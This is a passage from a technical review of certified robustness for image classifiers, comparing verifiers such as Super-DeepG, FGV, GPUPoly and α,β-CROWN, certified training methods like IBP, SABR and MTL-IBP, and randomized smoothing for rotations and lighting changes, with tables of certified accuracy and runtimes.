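| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 0.0002° | 0.0125° | 63.2 / 63.1 | 1.04 / 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing 2% | 0.002% | 0.1% | 18.7 / 19.4 | 0.17 / 0.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling 2% | 0.002% | 0.1% | 15.2 / 15.9 | 0.16 / 0.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation 5° | 0.001° | 0.08° | 13.1 / 13.0 | 0.79 / 1.28 |

For CIFAR-10 rotation, FGV needs 100,000 intervals and Super-DeepG 1,600, but each Super-DeepG interval takes about 60 times as long, so the two take about the same total time. On MNIST, FGV is 85 times faster. The comparison deliberately matches the accuracies, so it doesn't show what Super-DeepG could certify with smaller intervals. Testing that would have shown whether FGV's loose bounds caused more of the CGT network's 17-point gap between clean and certified accuracy.

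The CGT network is also much harder for Super-DeepG to certify than the PGD-trained one. Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent of images on the PGD network with intervals of one degree, but needed intervals 80 times narrower to certify a similar share on the CGT network. This is probably because CGT training used intervals of 0.001 degrees, so it did not keep the network easy to bound over wider ones. A network trained to be provable with one verifier may therefore gain little from a more precise one.

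### Networks trained without geometric bounds

On the PGD-trained networks the ranking is clear. These are the results for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees:

| Verifier | Interval width | Certified (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 6 | 0.57 |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 19 | 5.39 |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23 | 44.4 |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 23 | 443 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65 | 1.90 |

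FGV stalled in the same way on other tasks. It stopped at 24 per cent for CIFAR-10 scaling, where Super-DeepG certified 75 per cent, and at 70 per cent for MNIST rotation, where Super-DeepG certified 98 per cent.

In exact arithmetic, interval bounds keep tightening as the intervals shrink, so FGV should not stop at 23 per cent when at least 65 per cent of the images are robust. Cohen and colleagues don't explain why it does, but rounding may be part of the reason. At an angle of 10 degrees, an interval of 0.000002 degrees is only about twice as wide as the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so the program can barely represent it. If rounding is what limits FGV here, faster hardware wouldn't help.

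### Tiny ImageNet and runways

For Tiny ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a 3.6-million-parameter residual network (ResNet) from a verification contest. It classified 59 of the first 100 test images correctly. The table gives FGV's best result before FGV ran out of memory or stopped improving.

| Transformation | FGV, certified | FGV, seconds | Super-DeepG, certified | Super-DeepG, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
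| Rotation 5° | 10 | about 10 | 18 | 3.7 |
| Scaling 2% | 35 | 13.0 | 36 | 4.3 |
| Shearing 2% | 47 | 9.0 | 48 | 3.2 |

Super-DeepG took about a third of the time, but for scaling and shearing it verified only one more image. For rotation, 41 of the 59 correctly classified images remained unverified.

Cohen and colleagues emphasise that this network had no geometric training. It did about as well as CGT's best Tiny ImageNet network on rotation and much better on scaling and shearing. The comparison is rough, because one network was tested on 100 images and the other on many more, and the contest network has far higher clean accuracy. The contest network had probably received certified training against pixel noise, since its creators mention using CROWN to train its CIFAR-100 counterparts.

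Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that find the runway during aircraft landings, using a dataset of landing images called LARD. They haven't done this yet, and all their experiments are on classification. Their stated next step is to extend the work to object detection. A detector draws a box around the runway, and when the image rotates, the correct box moves with it. The verifier would therefore have to compare the network's output with a box that changes with the rotation, instead of with a fixed class.

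### Passing the lines through larger networks

Super-DeepG speeds up the bounding of the pixels. GPU programs for passing the bounds through the network, DeepG's slower step on ResNets, are older.

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, presented GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. DeepPoly's slowest part is back-substitution, its backward pass through the layers. Each step multiplies two matrices, and DeepPoly repeats the whole process for every layer. For n layers of N neurons each, this takes on the order of

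n² · N³

operations. GPUPoly avoids much of this work in two ways. In a convolutional network, each neuron depends on only a small block of the layer before. If a block is W neurons wide, the block it depends on one layer earlier has width

W′ = (W − 1)·s + f

where f is the width of the filter and s the step by which it moves. Going back from one neuron through a 3×3 filter and then a 2×2 filter, each moving one pixel at a time, gives blocks 3 and 4 wide. GPUPoly stores only these blocks and leaves out the zeros around them. It also runs cheap interval bounds first and skips back-substitution for every ReLU that they already show to be always on or always off, since linear bounds are exact there.

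On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, verification time per image fell from 309 seconds on a 14-core processor to 4.5 milliseconds on a GPU, and both programs verified the same 138 of 232 images. A 34-layer ResNet with nearly a million neurons took 34.5 milliseconds per image.

These times depend heavily on how the network was trained. An ordinarily trained MNIST network with 88,000 neurons took 266 milliseconds, nearly 60 times as long as the larger CIFAR-10 network, which had certified training. Certified training tends to leave few ReLUs undecided, so GPUPoly can skip most of the work. But according to Serre, Müller and colleagues' poster for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, GPUPoly was no faster than DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks, which are the kind Super-DeepG handles best.

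Müller and colleagues also compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, which is faster but less precise. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP bounds for noise of 8/255, GPUPoly verified 3,298 images and CROWN-IBP verified 3,289. On a network of the same size trained with DiffAI, the counts were 2,838 for GPUPoly and 1,672 for CROWN-IBP. On an ordinary fully connected network with much smaller noise, GPUPoly verified 4,519 images and CROWN-IBP verified none. As with Super-DeepG and FGV, the more precise verifier verified almost no additional images on a network trained for the less precise one. All of these tests used pixel noise, but Müller and colleagues wrote that GPUPoly could also certify geometric changes and that they expected its speed to benefit robust training.

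GPUPoly's proofs account for every rounding error, which doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the operations. The CROWN-IBP program in the comparison does not account for them, so a rounding error could in principle produce a false proof. Super-DeepG passes its lines through the network with the same software library as the CROWN-IBP program.

Kouvaros and colleagues extended this skipping in 2025 with dynamic back-substitution. Partway back through the network, their program inserts linear bounds already computed in a quick forward pass. If these show that a ReLU is always on, the program drops that neuron and continues with the rest. The check itself takes time, so the program uses a simple rule to estimate whether it will save more time than it takes. Without the rule, the gain on ResNet-34 disappeared.

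They tested brightness changes on two standard pretrained networks, ResNet-18 (11.7 million parameters) and ResNet-34 (21.8 million). The bounds stayed the same, and verification time fell by up to 39 per cent on ResNet-18 and 35 per cent on ResNet-34. But the time savings appeared only for tiny changes. At a brightness shift of 0.0001, the method proved 39 of 50 properties on ResNet-18, in about 200 seconds each. At 0.01 it proved none and saved almost no time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the 256-step scale is 0.0039, so even a shift of 0.01 is less than three steps. Covering shifts of up to 0.1 in pieces of 0.0001 would take 1,000 pieces and more than two days per image.

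### auto_LiRPA, α,β-CROWN and the 2026 contest

Super-DeepG builds on auto_LiRPA, a library that automatically computes linear bounds for PyTorch networks, including ResNets and transformers. Super-DeepG connects to the library as a first layer, much like the lighting layer in front of a classifier.

The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on the same library. It uses gradient ascent to adjust the free slope λ of each undecided ReLU's lower line and tighten the final bound. If the proof still fails, it picks an undecided ReLU and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, since the ReLU is exactly linear in each. The GPU works on many cases at once, but each further split can double the number of cases.

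α,β-CROWN had the highest score at VNN-COMP (2021), the annual contest for neural network verifiers, and again in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Ten of the 13 tools chose a machine with a GPU, compared with three of eleven in 2022. The contest has also grown since the previous year, when eight teams took part, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) record in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

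In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems with either a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then computes auto_LiRPA's bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Much of the leading tools' strength therefore comes from what they do after the first bounds fail.

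The table shows the range of image networks in the contest and how many problems α,β-CROWN settled.

| Network | Parameters | Allowed change | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | Noise on one pixel up to all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | Pixel noise | 177 of 200 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Pixel noise | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | Pixel noise of 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
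| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 |
| MNIST with learned shearing | 0.3–0.9 million | Output of an image generator | 72 of 72 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN settled a much smaller share of their verification problems.

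Semantic perturbations play a small part in VNN-COMP. MetaRoom lets the camera move by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by around 0.00025 degrees. It also gives the verifier a separate interval for each pixel, which discards the link between pixels. The shearing benchmark keeps this link because a generator network produces the sheared digits and the verifier treats generator and classifier as one network. But the proof covers only the images this generator can produce, which may differ from exact shears. Bias fields remain as one of four sources for a set of deliberately hardened problems. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof over a continuous range of rotations or contrast changes applied to a photograph by formula. A high VNN-COMP score is therefore little evidence of how well a verifier would handle the tasks that DeepG, FGV and Super-DeepG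 were built for.

The contest also shows that speed still limits proofs against pixel noise. One benchmark uses six networks trained with state-of-the-art certified methods. Before the contest, its creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For one CIFAR-10 network, 1,433 images were still undecided at the limit. Those images alone took more than 16 days of computing.

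### What training on precise bounds would cost

Cohen and colleagues trained no networks on Super-DeepG's bounds, but their verification times allow an estimate. For CIFAR-10 rotation, Super-DeepG took 1.90 seconds for 20 intervals of one degree, or about 0.1 seconds per interval. If training used one random interval per image, as CGT does, the bounds for one epoch would take

50,000 × 0.095 s ≈ 4,750 s ≈ 1.3 hours

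A whole epoch of CGT takes 6 seconds. Over the 90 epochs in which CGT uses its interval loss, the precise bounds would take about five days on the V100 GPU that Cohen and colleagues used. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, would probably add at least as much time again. It also needs memory for the intermediate results of back-substitution. Müller and colleagues found in 2020 that a standard PyTorch version of full CROWN ran out of memory on networks of around 170,000 neurons, even without training, though the CIFAR-10 network here has only 45,000.

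Narrower intervals would take far less time to verify. On the CGT network, Super-DeepG took 0.97 seconds for 1,600 intervals of 0.0125 degrees, or 0.6 milliseconds each. At that speed, verifying one interval per image would add 30 seconds to an epoch. Narrow intervals need only a coarser mesh and leave fewer ReLUs undecided, which probably explains most of the difference. The estimated added time per epoch therefore ranges from half a minute to more than an hour, depending mainly on interval width.

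Storing the lines, which don't depend on the network's weights, would save part of this time. Training would then pick at random from a fixed set of intervals. For the 1,600 narrow intervals, the lines for all CIFAR-10 training images would take up nearly 4 terabytes, compared with 49 gigabytes for the 20 wide ones, so recomputing them is more practical. Cutting the samples from 1,000 to ten reduced the total time from 7.58 to 1.90 seconds, so choosing the lines must have taken most of the original time. Cohen and colleagues don't time the two steps separately, so it's unknown how much of the remaining 1.90 seconds storage would save.

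## Do tighter bounds train better networks? The experience with norm-bounded noise

Super-DeepG computes precise bounds for a narrow interval of angles quickly enough for a training loop. Training on these bounds would help only if gradient descent can reduce a loss built from them. Most of the evidence comes from work on L-infinity noise, where training on tighter bounds has often produced worse networks.

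Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks on five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds it had trained on. Besides IBP and CROWN, they tested three methods of intermediate tightness:

- hBox carries linear functions through the network but falls back on a plain interval at every undecided ReLU.
- CROWN-IBP (R) takes the ReLUs' input ranges from IBP and the final bounds from CROWN.
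- DeepZ differs from CROWN only in the lower line for an undecided ReLU, which it draws parallel to the upper one.

The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for small convolutional networks, with noise of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The tightness score reflects how much noise each method can certify on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a higher score means tighter bounds.

| Bounds | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Loss has jumps | Loss highly sensitive |
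|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 | yes | yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory | yes | yes |

IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, where CROWN-IBP (R) led by 0.7 points.

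The hBox result shows that the problem is finding good weights. hBox's bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so hBox could certify at least 86.8 per cent of images on the IBP-trained MNIST network. However, gradient descent on hBox's own loss found weights that reach only 83.7 per cent.

### A bound that jumps

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes, discontinuity and sensitivity. One neuron is enough to show the first. Let its input x lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and let w be the only weight:

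y = ReLU(x + w) + 1

For w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible y is 1. CROWN and DeepPoly bound an undecided ReLU from below by either zero or the ReLU's own input, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper lines. Here the choice switches at w = 0, so the lower bound on y is

1 for −1 ≤ w ≤ 0, and w for 0 < w ≤ 1

As w passes zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the neuron changes smoothly. IBP gives 1 on both sides, which happens to be exact.

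*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how a jump misleads training. Suppose we minimise the bound by gradient descent, starting from w = 0.5. The slope is 1, so gradient descent lowers w towards zero, where the bound is lowest. If a step takes w below zero, the bound jumps to 1 and the slope becomes zero, so w stays where it is.

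In a larger network, CROWN's bounds can jump when an undecided ReLU's input range becomes symmetric around zero, and hBox's can jump when a ReLU stops being undecided. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds of IBP and DeepZ never jump.

### Sensitivity, and a test of the jumps

To measure sensitivity, Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and ask how complicated the bound is as a function of δ. With IBP it consists of straight pieces. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which divides one bound by another, and each further layer combines these fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach

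2 · 3^B · M^(B+1)

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B the number of hidden layers after the first. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons already allow a degree of 60,000. This is a worst-case limit, but functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Comparing five methods that differ in several ways can't show which difference matters. Jovanović and colleagues ran a better test by using IBP alone and deliberately loosening it. Widening every interval before a ReLU by 1 on each side gave 80.0 per cent certified accuracy on MNIST. In other versions, the widening varied between 0 and 1 and jumped at regular points, which made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. The version with the fewest jumps reached 81.8 per cent, while the one with a thousand times as many reached only 57.0 per cent. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the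 harm from a few jumps, but very many jumps ruined training.

They also tried to improve the tighter methods by removing jumps or reducing sensitivity, but each change tended to make another property worse, and none of the modified methods beat IBP.

### What intervals cannot prove

IBP has limits of its own that better training can't remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, place points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can always classify these points correctly under any shift of up to α, for α below 1. But IBP cannot prove this for any such network once there are

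⌈2/α⌉ + 5

points or more, which is nine for α = 0.5. For ReLU networks of any depth or shape, three points are enough to defeat IBP if the regions to be proved extend all the way to one another.

The three-point theorem depends on regions with no gap between them, so it is less of a problem for image classifiers than it sounds. Jovanović and colleagues cite an earlier result that networks certified with IBP can approximate any continuous function to any precision. If images of different classes are well over 16/255 apart, the theorem doesn't rule out high certified accuracy at 8/255.

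Training must still find such a network by gradient descent. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that IBP training of a wide two-layer network reaches zero training error with high probability if the noise radius is small enough. The largest radius the proof covers shrinks quickly as the number of pixels and training examples grows, and widening the network does not extend the guarantee beyond it.

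### How IBP training reshapes a network

Take two layers without ReLUs. The first computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second adds and subtracts these two values, which gives 2x₁ and 2x₂. If each input varies by up to ε, each output varies by up to 2ε. IBP allows 4ε, because it takes absolute values in each layer before opposite signs can cancel:

true radius = |W₂W₁| ε,  IBP radius = |W₂| |W₁| ε

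In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) call the ratio of the two radii, here 1/2, the tightness of the network.

In an untrained network, IBP's bounds loosen rapidly with depth. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues calculate in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (2024) that a random linear map that preserves lengths widens IBP's intervals by a factor of about √(2n/π), where n is the number of neurons. This factor is about 8 for 100 neurons. After five such layers, IBP's intervals are about 4,000 times as wide as the best possible ones.

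IBP training removes most of this error by changing the weights so that little cancellation remains. IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that with d inputs and d outputs, this normally leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix free. With d = 10, 19 signs can be chosen freely, and they determine the other 81.

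This restricts what the network can compute, which helps explain why IBP training lowers clean accuracy so much. In experiments with ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues found that IBP training brought tightness almost to 1, while training without IBP barely raised it. The best certified networks came from methods that raised tightness only partway.

Strong regularisation sometimes helps. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained with pure IBP resisted attacks better than those trained with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 when the noise was large. This result used shallower networks and longer training.

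### Using less of IBP

The leading methods keep IBP but weaken its influence. SABR starts with a PGD search for an adversarial input. It then places a small box of radius λε around that input, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the box inward if part of it would lie outside the allowed set. SABR applies IBP only to this box. With ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.25, for example, the box has a radius of 2/255.

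SABR's loss is not an upper bound for the whole set, so a precise verifier has to provide the guarantee after training. Certified Geometric Training (CGT) makes a similar compromise but draws its intervals at random.

MTL-IBP mixes two losses directly:

(1 − α) · (loss at the PGD input) + α · (IBP loss)

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure IBP training. Very small values can work best. On Tiny ImageNet, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested a similar mixture with α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α kept raising clean accuracy, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

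Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design already trained adversarially. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains the new network's last hidden layer to produce outputs close to the teacher's. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the PGD term of the mixed loss with one that trains the network to match the teacher's class probabilities.

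### Smoothing the loss of tight bounds

Balauca and colleagues keep the tight bounds and repair their loss instead. They replace the loss at weights θ with its average over small random changes to those weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + e) ],  e ~ N(0, σ²)

The averaged loss has no jumps. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the drop at w = 0 becomes a slope, and the bound is lowest near w = 0.17, where gradient descent can converge.

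The first method, PGPE, estimates the slope of the loss without computing gradients, by comparing the loss at many pairs of opposite weight changes. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for a three-layer convolutional network. The same precise verifier certified every network.

| Dataset and noise | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
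|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.1 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 22.2 |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beat IBP in every row, which supports the explanation based on jumps and sensitivity. But ordinary IBP training still gave the best result for the larger noise on each dataset.

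A second method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights and runs up to 40 times faster. It is flawed in theory because a gradient does not reflect a nearby jump. At w = 0 in the example, the gradients average +0.5, but the slope of the smoothed bound is about −3.5.

Smoothing with RGS still raised the share of images that DeepPoly training certified, from 53.2 to 54.9 per cent, on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with noise of 2/255. MTL-IBP certified 53.8 per cent and plain IBP only 45.4. Jovanović and colleagues used only large noise in their main comparison, so the advantage of loose bounds may not extend to small perturbations.

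Speed still matters. MTL-IBP gets its best results on a seven-layer network with 17 million parameters, which Balauca and colleagues found too slow to train with DeepPoly. RGS only doubles the computation, so the obstacle is the time it takes to compute the DeepPoly bounds.

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) also trains on sets tighter than intervals, in batches on a GPU. The method gives every possible output its own gradient, pointing towards the centre of the output set, so training shrinks the set directly. The paper reports competitive results and fast proofs.

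### The best current results on CIFAR-10

The next table gives the clean and certified accuracies, in per cent, compiled in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. SortNet, the only network in it without ReLUs, uses layers that cannot amplify the difference between two inputs.

| Method | Noise 2/255 | Noise 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 |
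| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 |

At a noise radius of 2/255, the newer methods have about nine points more certified accuracy than plain interval bound propagation (IBP), and much higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, their clean accuracy is still higher, but they gain only half a point of certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at this radius, since SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does clearly better.

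Small differences between the leading ReLU methods mean little. A second AD-CERT run at 8/255 gave 35.6 per cent, and De Palma's four MTL-IBP runs at 2/255 averaged 63.2 per cent. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP-based methods for a range of trade-offs, all the best networks at 2/255 came from MTL-IBP and SABR.

A perfect verifier would raise these numbers by at most 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.9 at 8/255, because AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, leaves the AD-CERT networks with 68.4 and 36.7 per cent accuracy. Making a network provable reduces accuracy by much more. AD-CERT's teacher at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 73.6 per cent, 20 points higher than the certified network, and keeps 42.0 per cent under AutoAttack. But with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier couldn't prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images.

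### Does this apply to lighting and rotation?

For lighting changes, the result was the opposite: Henriksen and Lomuscio's tighter bounds trained much better networks than their looser ones.

The difference probably comes from where the bounds become loose. Pixel noise is already a box, so IBP represents the input exactly and all its errors arise inside the network, where training can reduce them. Under a lighting change, IBP treats the pixels as independent before the image reaches the classifier, so the network also has to withstand noise that no lighting change produces.

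However, the evidence from lighting is incomplete. Henriksen and Lomuscio's looser method was a form of CROWN-IBP, whose loss also has jumps and high sensitivity. They didn't test pure IBP, SABR or a mixed loss on the same task.

For rotations, whether tighter bounds train better networks may depend on the width of the angle intervals. CGT's intervals of 0.001 degrees are so narrow that a tighter enclosure would make almost no difference. Over a whole degree, pixels near the corners can change by more than 0.3, so training on a separate interval for each pixel would amount to training against very large noise. Precise linear bounds should help much more at that width, if gradient descent can minimize the resulting loss.

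Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would decide this. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, it would train the same network in three ways:

- IBP on a separate interval for each pixel, as in CGT
- linear bounds on the same pixel intervals
- linear bounds on Super-DeepG's lines, which keep the link to the angle

Each method would need to be trained at several interval widths, from 0.001 degrees to 1 degree, with equally careful tuning and repeated runs. The same precise verifier should certify all the networks, and a fine grid search should attack them. Comparing the first two methods would test the effect of tighter bounds inside the network, as the noise experiments did. Comparing the last two would measure the value of the link between pixels.

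If the third method matched CGT's 63 per cent certified accuracy with intervals of one degree, a proof would need about 20 pieces per image instead of 100,000, and the reduction would multiply with every added parameter. If it failed, repeating it with a smoothed loss would show whether jumps and sensitivity had caused the failure.

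## Guarantees for large networks without layer-by-layer bounds: smoothing and black-box search

Published results for deterministic verifiers on rotations go only up to Tiny ImageNet. Randomized smoothing reaches full-size ImageNet photographs because it doesn't compute bounds for each layer. It classifies an image by majority vote over randomly changed copies, and for any network, the share of votes for a class can change only gradually as the image changes. Li and colleagues applied this to lighting and geometric changes in transformation-specific smoothing (TSS).

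### From a vote to a guarantee

Brightness is the simplest case. For each vote, the program draws a shift from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds it to every pixel and records the network's prediction.

Suppose someone has already brightened the image by b. Each vote then uses a total shift of b plus the random draw, so the votes come from the same distribution moved by b. If b is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily. When the right class has a vote share of p on the original image, its share on the brightened image is at least

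Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |b|/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as

|b| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Li and colleagues used σ = 0.4 for brightness on ImageNet. The answer is then guaranteed for shifts of up to 0.4 if the right class gets 84.1 per cent of the votes, and up to 0.66 if it gets 95 per cent. In the second case, the right class keeps at least 74 per cent of the votes after a shift of 0.4.

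Computing p exactly would require infinitely many votes, so for lighting changes TSS takes 100,000 votes and replaces p with a lower limit that has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high.

### Which changes compose

The argument works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Contrast and brightness together are resolvable. TSS writes them as eᵏ(x + b), and applying k₁ and b₁ followed by k₂ and b₂ gives

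e^(k₂) · ( e^(k₁)(x + b₁) + b₂ ) = e^(k₁+k₂) · ( x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂ )

which has the same form. The factor e^(−k₁) stretches or shrinks the random brightness shift, so TSS also has to allow for a change in the distribution's width. Gaussian blur is resolvable too.

Clipping pixel values breaks the rule. For example, multiplying a pixel value of 0.8 by 1.5 to raise the contrast gives 1.2, which clipping reduces to 1. Multiplying by two thirds to reverse the change then gives 0.67 instead of 0.8. TSS therefore leaves clipping out, though Li and colleagues suggest it could be handled by adding the two clipping thresholds as parameters.

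They also treat whole-pixel shifts with mirrored edges as resolvable, which seems to be wrong. If a row of pixels is 1, 2, 3, shifting it one place right pushes the 3 out of the frame, and shifting it back can't restore it. Whole-pixel shifts are exactly resolvable only if pixels that leave on one side come back on the other.

Rotations do not compose exactly because each one interpolates the image. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees. A vote over random angles on an already rotated image therefore uses images that a vote on the original would never include.

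### Covering every angle

For rotation, TSS votes over pixel noise instead of random angles. Noise does compose, so the same reasoning gives a radius. With normal noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel, the answer stays the same for all images within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

TSS rotates the image to many evenly spaced angles and takes a vote at each. If every image rotated to an angle in between is within R of a tested image, the proof covers the whole range.

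The remaining task is to bound M, the largest distance between any rotated image and its nearest tested neighbour. TSS measures the squared distance at n finer angles in each gap and uses a slope limit L for the angles between those, much as Super-DeepG corrects its lines with a mesh:

M² ≤ max over fine steps of [ average of the squared distances at the step's two ends + L·w ]

where w is the width of a fine step. L comes from the image's pixel values. The calculation doesn't involve the network, so the result can be stored and reused for any classifier.

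Li and colleagues tested different spacings on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and small brightness changes. The required vote share in the table follows from R > M if brightness is ignored. The last two columns give certified accuracy in per cent.

| Tested angles | Finer angles per gap | Average M | Vote share needed, σ = 0.05 | Certified, σ = 0.05 | Certified, σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
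| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 84.1% | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 99.6% | 42.0 | 60.4 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | unreachable | 1.2 | 29.2 |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | unreachable | 0.0 | 3.4 |

In the first row the tested angles are 0.036 degrees apart. In the last two rows the gaps are too large for σ = 0.05, because even if all 10,000 votes agree, the proven share is only about 99.9 per cent, which gives a radius of about 0.15. A few images still pass because M is an average, and low-contrast images change less as they rotate.

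Stronger noise makes the radius larger, so coarser spacing is enough. But the network then has to recognise noisier images, and the best certified accuracy drops from 70.2 to 61.2 per cent.

### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives accuracies in per cent on 500 test images per dataset. The "attacked" column shows an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest of three attacks. Without an attack, the ordinary networks scored 88.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 74.4 on ImageNet.

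| Allowed change | Dataset | TSS, clean | TSS, certified | Ordinary, attacked | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 82.4 | 9.6 | 45 |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 72.2 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 326 |
| Rotation 10° | CIFAR-10 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 53 |
| Rotation 30° | CIFAR-10 | 82.6 | 63.6 | 21.4 | 141 |
| Rotation 30° | ImageNet | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.0 | 2,358 |
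| Rotation 30°, brightness ±20% | ImageNet | 45.8 | 26.8 | 21.2 | 2,476 |

Each certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. For rotation, TSS takes up to 10,000 votes per angle, but it moves to the next angle once the votes establish a large enough radius, and it stops testing an image at the first angle that fails. Even so, a rotation proof on ImageNet took 39 minutes on average with one T4 GPU and a 24-core processor. At that rate, the 500 images take about two weeks.

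The ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s. For rotation, Li and colleagues took a network that others had trained to withstand noise and fine-tuned it for two epochs on images with random rotations of up to 35 degrees, random brightness changes and noise of standard deviation 0.5. An extra loss term penalised the network for giving different answers to random versions of the same image. They did little tuning and expect better training to improve the results.

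The guarantee for lighting barely lowers clean accuracy, and it covers changes that reduce an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to zero. The result for rotation on ImageNet is much weaker. Clean accuracy is 28 points below the ordinary network's, and accuracy under attack is almost the same, at 37.8 per cent for TSS and 37.0 for the ordinary network. Smoothing made robustness to rotation provable on ImageNet but barely improved accuracy under the attacks tried.

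The noise probably explains most of the lost accuracy. A standard deviation of 0.5 is half the range from black to white. Halving it to 0.25 raised clean accuracy to 55.6 per cent but cut certified accuracy to 9.8 per cent, while doubling it to 1.0 lowered both, to 32.2 and 20.0 per cent. CIFAR-10 needs only a tenth as much noise, partly because its images are smaller. A 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same average change per pixel gives seven times the L2 distance.

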